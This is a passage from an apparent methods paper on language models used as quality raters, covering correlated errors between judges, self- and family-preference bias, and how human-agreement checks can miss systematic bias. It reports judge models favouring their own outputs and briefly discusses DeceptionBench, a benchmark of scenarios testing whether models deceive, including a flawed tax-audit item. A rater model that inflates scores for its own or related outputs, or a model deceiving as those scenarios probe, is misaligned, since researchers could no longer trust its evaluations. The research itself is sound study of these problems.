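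Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Newer models fit this trend. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models given the same type of prompt were right 66% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.20.

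The strong judges have about the same amount of shared error as the weak ones, even though their errors are more correlated. A correlation measures the shared part as a proportion, and the strong judges have far less private error. The covariance of two judges' errors, which corresponds to the variance of *c* in the formula, is the correlation multiplied by the error rate and the accuracy. That gives 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.041 for the strong judges and 0.20 × 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.045 for the weak ones. Some of the strong judges' shared error may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since a few wrong labels would make up much of an 8% error rate.

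Better models thus reduce the part of the error that behaves like noise, and the remaining error depends increasingly on *h*. The studies of judges show that raters share errors with one another, but they don't measure *h*. The bias in an adjusted estimate depends on whether the subject model's *choices* respond to those errors.

Models with very different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports tests of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Three ordinary language models judged the 84 graded items on which Jev was most confidently wrong, and 96% of their verdicts matched Jev's answer. The expected figure was about 50% if the errors were independent apart from general harshness or leniency.

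One explanation the researchers consider is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the texts given to the models. If so, the error comes from the rating instructions. A subject model that chooses between proposals does not receive those instructions, so they would not lead it to make the same error, and *h* could be close to zero. An error that comes from shared training, such as a preference for certain phrases, is much more likely to affect the subject model's choices.

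### What additional raters contribute

Researchers often average the ratings of several models in the hope that their errors cancel. The effective number of raters measures how far this works. If *n* raters have equally large errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

raters with independent errors. As *n* grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/*ρ*.

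*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent raters, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Changing the prompt or temperature made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Errors were nearly as correlated between models from different families as between models from the same family.

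The three frontier judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a larger frontier panel doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding poor raters can therefore raise the effective number while making the rating worse.

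The number also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two votes for matching a single correct label, and between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels for reproducing how human opinion divided on each item. Adding any number of similar models would have raised the human-label figure by at most 6%. The items came from the same collection as Kohli's, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence. Averaging quality ratings is probably closer to reproducing human opinion than to matching a correct label.

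For a covariate, averaging can even make the estimate worse. Suppose that in the worked example, every rater in a panel has the same shared error, with a variance of 0.25, and its own private error, also with a variance of 0.25:

| Raters averaged | Spurious effect if *h* = 0 | Spurious effect if *h* = 0.5 | Spurious effect if *h* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.031 | −0.156 |
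| 9 | 0.109 | 0.011 | −0.185 |
| No limit | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Averaging across raters removes only the private error, not the shared error. If the subject ignores the shared error, the bias levels off at 0.1. If the subject weighs it as heavily as quality, the bias disappears. If the subject weighs it much more heavily, removing the private error more than doubles the bias, because the private error had been masking part of it. Correction methods that assume independent raters have the same problem, because they treat what the raters have in common as the truth.

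Choosing raters from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often pairs of models both accept a false claim, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

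If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they would both accept 4% even if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each model's error rate fell to 15%, they would both accept only 6.8%. A researcher choosing between a more accurate rater and one less similar to the subject model therefore can't assume that similarity matters more.

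### Agreement between raters

Researchers often report that two or more raters agreed and treat this as evidence that the ratings are valid. Agreement does show that private error is small, but it can't distinguish shared error from quality. Adding *c* to quality, or counting it as error, leaves every score the same:

*W* = *Q* + *c* + *u* = (*Q* + *c*) + *u*

Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no analysis of the raters' scores alone can identify their shared error without further assumptions. The missing information has to come from outside the panel.

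In the worked example, two raters that share this error would have a within-group correlation of 1.25/1.5 = 0.83. A researcher who mistook this correlation for the conditional reliability would expect random error to leave a spurious effect of 0.083. The true reliability is 0.67, and the true spurious effect is 0.167 if the subject doesn't share the error.

For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

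Models can also agree with one another more than people do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, measured agreement on how comprehensive an analysis was. Alpha was 0.41 among three judge models and 0.09 among three human annotators. Each model's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the models followed a shared pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

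The human ratings are too noisy to establish that firmly. If 0.09 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The models fell short of 0.48, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, made a fairer comparison by always correlating one rater with one other rater. Five models and three people scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages:

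| What the raters scored | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

For the first two properties, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only about three fifths to two thirds as strong. Noise in the human scores can't explain this gap, since it also lowers the correlation between two people. Most of the gap disappeared for checkable requirements. Ratings of style, tone and overall quality are more like the language ratings, so agreement between models is least informative for the properties researchers most often want to control for.

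Shared errors can also run in one direction. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judge models with clinicians on 50 chatbot answers to medical questions. All four passed more answers than the stricter clinician did. GPT-5.5, for instance, erred toward leniency 16 times and toward strictness once. The leniency was concentrated in cases where the available information didn't settle the clinical question. If one condition contained more of those cases, all four judges would over-score it, and averaging their scores would not remove the bias.

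Whether a departure from human ratings counts as an error also depends on whose ratings define the construct. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and paid crowdworkers had rated. One judge model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did. The same model rating could therefore be a decent control for quality as experts judge it but useless if quality is defined by the crowd's ratings.

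Without human labels, a researcher can at best prove that some shared error exists. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share an error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for the shared error. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but this check could prove an error in only 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

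## Self-preference and family preference in quality ratings

Researchers sometimes ask a rater model to score texts that it or a closely related model wrote. Any favouritism would affect only the condition that contains those texts, so it would be a differential error (*k* in the earlier formula).

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Family preference is the same tendency towards outputs of other models from the rater's developer or model series. Both differ from a general preference for model-written text, where a model scores any language model's prose above equally good human prose. Suppose a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model each score a proposal that the GPT model wrote. The Claude and Gemini models score it 0.5 too high, and the GPT model scores it 0.7 too high. The 0.5 reflects the general preference, which all three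 share, and only the remaining 0.2 is self-preference. Replacing the GPT rater with the Claude one would remove the 0.2 but leave the 0.5.

### Shared taste in the "AI–AI bias" experiments

In the published version of their study, Laurito and colleagues report that people and models chose GPT-4's text over the human original at these rates:

| What the text described | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
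| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

When GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, the gap for films disappeared (57% and 56%). Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text, and the researchers call the human figures preliminary. Still, the choice of assistants alone is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap for products.

The same five models wrote the texts and chose between them, so the data can also be used to test whether each model favoured its own writing. Żatuchin did this in October 2026 by rebuilding the results from 21,828 valid choices. He adjusted for how much the choosers as a group liked each writer's text and for how much each chooser preferred model-written text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text is the own-model premium. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and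 other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point premium, but it could easily have missed a three-point one. It provides little evidence about family preference, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models from the same company. Żatuchin also runs a business that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a stake in the answer, though anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts. His result fits the original finding well. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, so GPT-4's apparent preference for its own descriptions is mostly one that the other models share.

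### The circularity in measuring self-preference

A judge that picks its own answers 90% of the time may be biased, or it may write the best answers. Telling these apart requires a measure of quality, which for open-ended text usually comes from another model. The researcher therefore still has the original problem of how to measure quality.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as a "gold judgment". Its bias score is the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judges pick them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the gold judges preferred them 54.5% of the time, so its bias score was −2.2 percentage points. The gold judges agreed with people on 74 of 100 test items. But any preference the gold judges share with the judge being tested cancels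 out of the score, so the method can't detect a general preference for model prose.

A judge's incompetence can also raise its bias score. The smallest Qwen model tested, with half a billion parameters, had a bias score of 41.7 points against the same Llama model. If the gold judges picked the Qwen model's answers 8% of the time, a judge that guessed would pick them 50% of the time and get a score of 42 without any self-preference.

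In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a baseline for this problem. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge picked its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured how often the judge picked that. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 points remained after subtracting the baseline. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 62%, and 19.3 points remained, which is still substantial.

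Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. But the 89.6% shouldn't be used to scale down the results of every self-preference study. An unbiased judge that can't tell the answers apart picks its own worse answer half the time, so the uncorrected figure was bound to be large. For subjective tasks, Roytburg and colleagues also used models to decide which answer was worse.

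The baseline changes which models look risky. Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, but after Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction, larger models tended to show more bias. If small models were guessing, that would explain much of the disagreement.

A third approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models on a ten-point scale. They paired answers whose scores were within a quarter of a point, then compared how often each judge picked its own answer with how often it picked a given answer when other models had written both. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. The bias ranged from −22.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +30.7 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

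The pairs were equal only according to the two scoring models, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.66. If the models overrated Claude's answers, most other judges would also have chosen against those answers, and Claude would have appeared to disfavour itself when it was only agreeing with them. Ruling this out requires knowing how the other judges chose between the same answers.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

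*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is built around that comparison. The study used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study measures only family preference.

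Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge *j* gives candidate family *c*, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. It has three parts:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*<sub>c</sub> + *γ*<sub>jc</sub>

*b*<sub>c</sub> is the candidate's general strength, as rated by the whole panel, and *γ*<sub>jc</sub> is the extra support that this particular judge gives it. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support for Qwen isolates the Qwen judge's bias. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, this comparison runs down a column, so *b* cancels and leaves 4/3 × *γ*. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other three families runs along a row and gives 4/3 × (*b* + *γ*), which makes a strong family's judge look biased.

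| Family | Support from its own judge | Row-wise difference | Column-wise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The row-wise measure shows a heavy bias in Qwen and none in Yi, but the column-wise measure shows preferences of the same size in both. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the row-wise figures correlated at 0.95 with the families' general strength.

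The average column-wise difference is 6.7 percentage points. This is slightly larger than the bias of one judge, because the other judges also give the candidate less support when it faces their own families. Judges gave their own family an average support of 0.551, about five points more than the 0.5 that a panel without family preference would give.

The effect had the same direction in all 72 alternative analyses, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the effect from 6.7 to 3.7 points. Position bias probably hid some of the effect, because judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties.

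Awuni and colleagues also used two human annotators, who did not know which model wrote each answer. They agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, for 266 of 400 pairs. Adding their verdicts to a regression left the family coefficient almost unchanged (0.370 before and 0.382 after). This test is weaker than it seems because every judge saw every candidate. Having a judge from the same family was therefore already unrelated to quality, so controlling for quality could hardly have changed the coefficient. The design itself is better evidence than this test, but it can't establish which judges are mistaken. A Yi judge might be right about Yi's answers while the other three are too harsh.

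### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and the text it produces usually has a high probability under that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers for this reason. GPT-4 showed significant self-preference even though nobody told the judges who wrote each answer. Judges also gave high-probability text higher ratings than people did.

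Awuni and colleagues tested whether this could explain family preference. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to tokens in their own family's answers as to tokens in other families' answers. When the researchers added this difference to their regression, the family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This doesn't establish that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because coefficients in this kind of regression can change whenever a new variable is added. Something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, might make a text both more probable and better rated. The researchers also measured probability over only the first 400 characters of each answer. To test whether familiarity causes the preference, an experiment would need to change how predictable a text is without changing its quality.

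If familiarity is the cause, the three preferences may differ only in degree. A model's own prose would be the most predictable to it, prose from other models in its family slightly less so, and human prose the least. Human authors who write very predictably would then also get higher ratings.

### Selections without prose, and labels on their own

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose story elements instead of writing prose. Each of ten models made 30 selections of 20 elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify the source of a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored the 300 unlabelled selections from 1 to 7.

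Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. After adjusting for each judge's harshness and the quality of each model's selections, the average self-preference was 0.181 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings. Without these two judges, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

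A judge that gives everything the same score can look biased in such an analysis. If the other judges rate its selections poorly and it doesn't, the difference shows up as favouritism in the regression. But individual judges can still be biased when the average effect is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary by judge, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the property. A study normally uses one rater or a few, so this spread matters more than the average.

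They argue that the result counts against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections ought to be familiar to it. The result does count against a broad version of that explanation, in which any habitual choice counts as familiar, but not against a preference for probable text, because no judge had written any of the sentences.

In a second experiment, the researchers told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", whether or not this was true. Scores were 0.43 points higher when the selection was labelled as the judge's own, while the true source made no detectable difference (0.02). Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

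Labels also affected the scores of full-length research proposals, which makes the finding more relevant to quality ratings of text. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 and novelty scores by 0.244 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.116, so a label can shift two covariates from the same rater in opposite directions.

### Medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians. All eight then scored and ranked all the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The main measure is a column-wise comparison between the rank a judge gives its own answer and the average rank the other seven give the same answer.

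On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher. One place in a ranking of eight is one rival out of seven, so this is equivalent to winning about 17 percentage points more comparisons. Results for four of the judges show how much depends on the measure:

| Judge | Places gained by its own answer | Difference in raw score (0 to 5) | Rivals it ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
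| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but still ranked them above nearly all other answers. It probably scores harshly in general, which would not be a problem in a covariate. Raw score differences are therefore a poor way to estimate *k*.

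Random error may explain the small effect for Qwen, because the panel ranked its answers near the bottom and an erratic judge would move them towards the middle. Random error can't explain the effects for Terra and Opus, because the other judges ranked their answers above the middle and it would have moved them down.

Judges also ranked the answers of their family's two models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Combined with the 1.22, it implies that models ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than those outside judges did, and their sibling's about 1.2 places higher. This suggests that switching the rater from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Terra would do little to remove the bias.

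Two other studies found exceptions. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had models mark answers as correct or incorrect. Four of five models marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 points, but Qwen3-4B did so 4.4 points less often. The difference was also positive in five of six comparisons within a family. These figures include each judge's general leniency, so they don't isolate favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that a small Gemma model overestimated itself by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark, whereas Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family.

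### What still divides the results

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the judges assessed. The effect was clearest for long answers to open questions, where a model's habits of style and reasoning have plenty of room to show. It was undetectable for short descriptions that had to convey the same facts and, on average, for selections that contained none of the judge's own prose. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence that style matters. When another model rewrote all the answers in one style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

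Whether particular models favour or disfavour their own answers remains unsettled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues, while Claude Sonnet 5 moderately favoured its own in the medical study. The studies used different model versions, tasks and methods, any of which could explain the difference. The medical study also cannot yet show which judges are wrong, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

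### The effect on a quality covariate

Family preference makes *k* positive when a model from the rater's family wrote the treated texts, so the analysis understates the subject model's preference for them. If a model from that family wrote the comparison texts instead, *k* is negative and the analysis overstates the subject's preference for the treated texts.

The worked example gives a rough idea of the size. The ratings there have a within-group standard deviation of 1.22. If a judge picks whichever of two unrelated texts it would rate higher, the difference between its choice rate and a reference rate translates into

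*k* = 1.22 × √2 × [*z*(judge's rate) − *z*(reference rate)]

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The true effect of authorship is zero, and random error alone gives an estimate of 0.167.

| Kind of preference | Judge's rate and reference rate | Approximate *k* | Estimated effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family preference, Awuni and colleagues | 55% and 50% | 0.2 | 0.09 |
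| Self-preference, Ansari and colleagues | 67% and 50% | 0.8 | −0.09 |
| Taste for GPT-4's film summaries, Laurito and colleagues | 70% and 58% | 0.6 | −0.02 |
| Taste for GPT-4's abstracts, Laurito and colleagues | 78% and 61% | 0.9 | −0.12 |
| Taste for GPT-4's product descriptions, Laurito and colleagues | 89% and 36% | 2.7 | −0.75 |

Family preference happens to cancel part of the residual confounding in this example.

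The last row is worse than no adjustment, which would give 0.5. The models in that experiment were recommending products rather than rating prose, and a rater with a precise definition of quality might do better. Even so, in a comparison of human and model text, the preferences that models share could easily cause more bias than family preference. In a comparison of two models' texts, the shared preferences largely cancel out, so family preference is the greater concern.

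### Blinding, outside raters and mixed panels

Hiding the author's name has no downside and prevents the label effects that Chae and colleagues found. The prompt should also not imply who wrote the text, as it would if a model rated its own text in the conversation where it wrote it.

Blinding does little to reduce self-preference that comes from the text itself. In the medical study, judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Naming the models slightly reduced self-preference, whereas the labels in the story experiment created a difference between ratings of the judge's own work and others' work. Those labels directly identified the judge's own work, but a product name does so only if the judge connects the name with itself.

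Rewriting every text in one style before rating it removes more of the cues. But if the subject model reads the originals, the ratings miss any quality that came from the style, so confounding from that quality remains. Detailed criteria don't reliably fix the bias either. Ansari and colleagues found an effect of 1.26 places without a rubric and 1.22 with one. But Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of the worst judges by 31.5% on average by having them choose the better answer on each of five properties.

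A rater from a family that wrote none of the texts cannot show self-preference or family preference, and using one is the simplest precaution when one or two families wrote the texts. Where possible, the rater should also come from a different family than the subject model, to limit the errors the two share. An outside rater still has the taste that models share, as the choices of all five models in the product experiment illustrate.

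Replacing a related rater with outside raters reduces the effect of family preference more than adding outside raters alongside it. Suppose a shared taste adds 0.6 to *k* for every rater, and family preference adds another 0.2 for the related rater. A panel of four that includes the related rater has an average *k* of 0.65, compared with 0.6 for a panel without it.

Mixed panels make more sense when models from many families wrote the texts and every available rater shares a family with at least one of them. Each family then has one judge that tends to favour it, and the preferences cancel if they are equally strong. The medical results suggest that they aren't, with gains from 0.32 to 2.94 places. Even so, Awuni and colleagues found that an unbalanced panel, in which one judge shared a family with one candidate, reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. A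 panel of models can't be balanced in this way for human-written texts, because no model shares a family with the writers.

If several raters score texts from several families, the researcher can estimate the family preference and subtract it. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, does this with a regression that has a term for each rater's strictness, a term for each responding model and a term for whether the two share a family. Raters were modestly more lenient towards their own family, and the benchmark reports the quality of each model's responses after removing that leniency. The same regression could remove family preference from a covariate before the main analysis, but not a preference that every rater shares.

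## Validating the rater for a particular experiment

Comparing raters with one another can reveal family preference, but detecting an error that every rater makes requires ratings from outside the panel, usually from people. Many studies collect some human ratings, report that the model agreed with them, and then use the model's scores for everything else. Whether the agreement justifies this depends on how the study uses the scores.

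### Validity belongs to a use

Suppose random error lowers the conditional reliability of a rater model's scores to 0.5. A researcher can still use the scores to rank chatbots by averaging them over 1,000 answers from each. The errors nearly cancel in the averages, so the ranking will almost always be right for chatbots whose true averages differ by 0.2. But using the same scores as a control in the worked example leaves a spurious effect of 0.25, because the regression uses each proposal's own score and the errors are not averaged out.

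A rater that scores all model-written text half a point too high doesn't change a ranking of chatbots, because each one gets the same extra half point. But in an experiment that compares human text with model text, this bias gives a *k* of 0.5.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of 45 questions for documenting a language model used as a judge, argues that such tools should be assessed by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. It notes that researchers typically stop after correlating the judge's scores with some reference, which covers only one part of validity. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) adds that a model can assign the same code as a person by responding to something that merely correlates with the construct. If good texts tend to be long, a quality rater that mostly responds to length will agree with people fairly well,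 but it will agree with them less well once an experiment changes length and quality separately.

### What agreement statistics measure

Four statistics are common in reports of validation:

- **Percentage agreement** is the share of texts that get the same label from the model and from people. It is easy to inflate when one label dominates. In the study of task preferences, models labelled 94% of questions free of obscenity. A rater that always gave that answer would agree with those labels 94% of the time and measure nothing.
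- **Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that chance would produce, so that rater would score zero. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.
- **Correlation** shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores a constant offset.
- **The intraclass correlation**, in the version that measures absolute agreement, also penalises a constant offset.

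None of these takes the experimental condition into account. Suppose the rater in the worked example has a random error variance of 0.25, so that *r* = 0.8, and that the human reference is perfect. The true effect of authorship is zero:

| Over-scoring of model-written proposals (*k*) | Correlation with the reference | Intraclass correlation | Estimated effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
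| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | −0.3 |

Most researchers would accept any of these agreement figures, yet the estimated effect ranges from 0.3 to −0.3. A small positive *k* raises the correlation because it exaggerates a real quality gap. Calculating the correlation separately for each condition doesn't reveal the problem either, since it is 0.89 in both conditions in every row.

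Kappa also doesn't measure whether labelling errors are spread unevenly. It is 0.90 in the earlier example of 2,000 proposals, where unevenly spread errors created a false bias against machine authorship.

### An agreement of 0.83 and a missing improvement

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package for analysing judge scores, and demonstrates it on a simulated case. In this case, a student is building an assistant that gives feedback on practice job interviews. She adds two dozen rules about plain writing to its prompt, and a judge model gives a score out of 25 to the feedback on 60 sessions, with and without the rules.

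In the simulation, the rules improve the feedback by 1.5 points but also shorten it, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores therefore show a difference of −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98), and the rules appear useless. The student then scores 15 pieces of feedback per condition herself, without knowing which prompt produced each one. The intraclass correlation between her scores and the judge's is 0.83, which seems to confirm the judge's result. But when she uses her scores to correct the estimate, it becomes 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32).

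Across 60 repetitions of the simulation, the uncorrected difference averaged 0.24 points, so *k* was about −1.26 for the plainer feedback. If a researcher used these scores to control for quality, the measured quality gap would be about a sixth of the true one. A subject model that responded only to quality would then appear to respond favorably to plainness as well.

Arawjo found the same problem in real data, 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters' average scores for the topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 out of 5 and did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six models from six providers. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, weighted kappa between the models and the trained raters was 0.66, which is conventionally considered substantial. The models' scores nevertheless differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002),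 mainly because the models overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. A different validation sample would not have revealed the problem either, since the median kappa over 300 draws was 0.63.

Arawjo's wider simulations suggest that good agreement can make false positives more likely. On five-point scales, false positives were most frequent when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because reducing random error raises agreement but also makes any remaining bias more likely to appear as a significant effect. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did lower the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. All these tests used the scores as outcomes. Scores used as a control pass on only part of their bias,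 but agreement is no better at revealing that bias.

### Agreement about flawed test items

A rater and a person can also agree because both rely on the same faulty material. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, has a reported human agreement of 97.1%. Gupta and colleagues read the scenarios and found that 27 (18%) had at least one prompt that left out a fact needed to tell whether the model was deceiving anyone. Seven scenarios contained garbled text.

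In one scenario, the model plays a junior associate, and a client wants it to present a certificate for a $50,000 donation in a tax audit. The judge's notes state that the client never made the donation, but the prompt doesn't, so a model that presents the certificate may simply be doing the task it was given. A person who read the judge's notes would probably agree with the judge that the answer is deceptive, so the agreement rate would stay high.

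Each scenario has six versions, which vary whose deception is at issue and what there is to gain from it. Some versions omit a fact that others include. Comparing versions could therefore produce a differential error from the items themselves, even if the judge applied its notes perfectly, so someone has to read the items as well as check the ratings. Gupta and colleagues also point to MASK, an honesty benchmark in which other researchers found systematic flaws in the labelling procedure despite 86.4% reported agreement.

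### Choosing and rating the validation sample

Validation starts with a written definition of the construct and a decision about its role. If the construct is a mediator and the estimand is the total effect, the researcher doesn't need the rating. Careful definitions can bring a model's ratings closer to people's. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, refined the instructions for six labelling tasks over several rounds, and kappa rose by 0.1 to 0.5 compared with instructions written in one go.

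In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise setting the required level of agreement in advance, based on the intended use. If the ratings will be used as a control, the researcher can derive the requirement from the bias formula. In the worked example, keeping the bias from each kind of error to 0.05 or less requires an *r* of at least 0.9 and a *k* no larger than about 0.11 in either direction.

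The sample should come from the experiment's own texts, drawn at random within each condition. Good agreement on a public benchmark gives no information about *k* for these proposals, and a sample of convenient or clear-cut cases will make the rater look better than it is.

At least two people should then rate each text without seeing who wrote it, its condition or the model's score. Fang and colleagues list a cheaper option, in which a strong model drafts the reference labels and people verify them. However, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 350 annotators, found that people who saw a model's suggestions readily adopted them and worked no faster. The models also performed significantly better when measured against the resulting labels. A validation sample made this way would therefore hide the errors the researcher is looking for.

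### Estimating reliability within conditions

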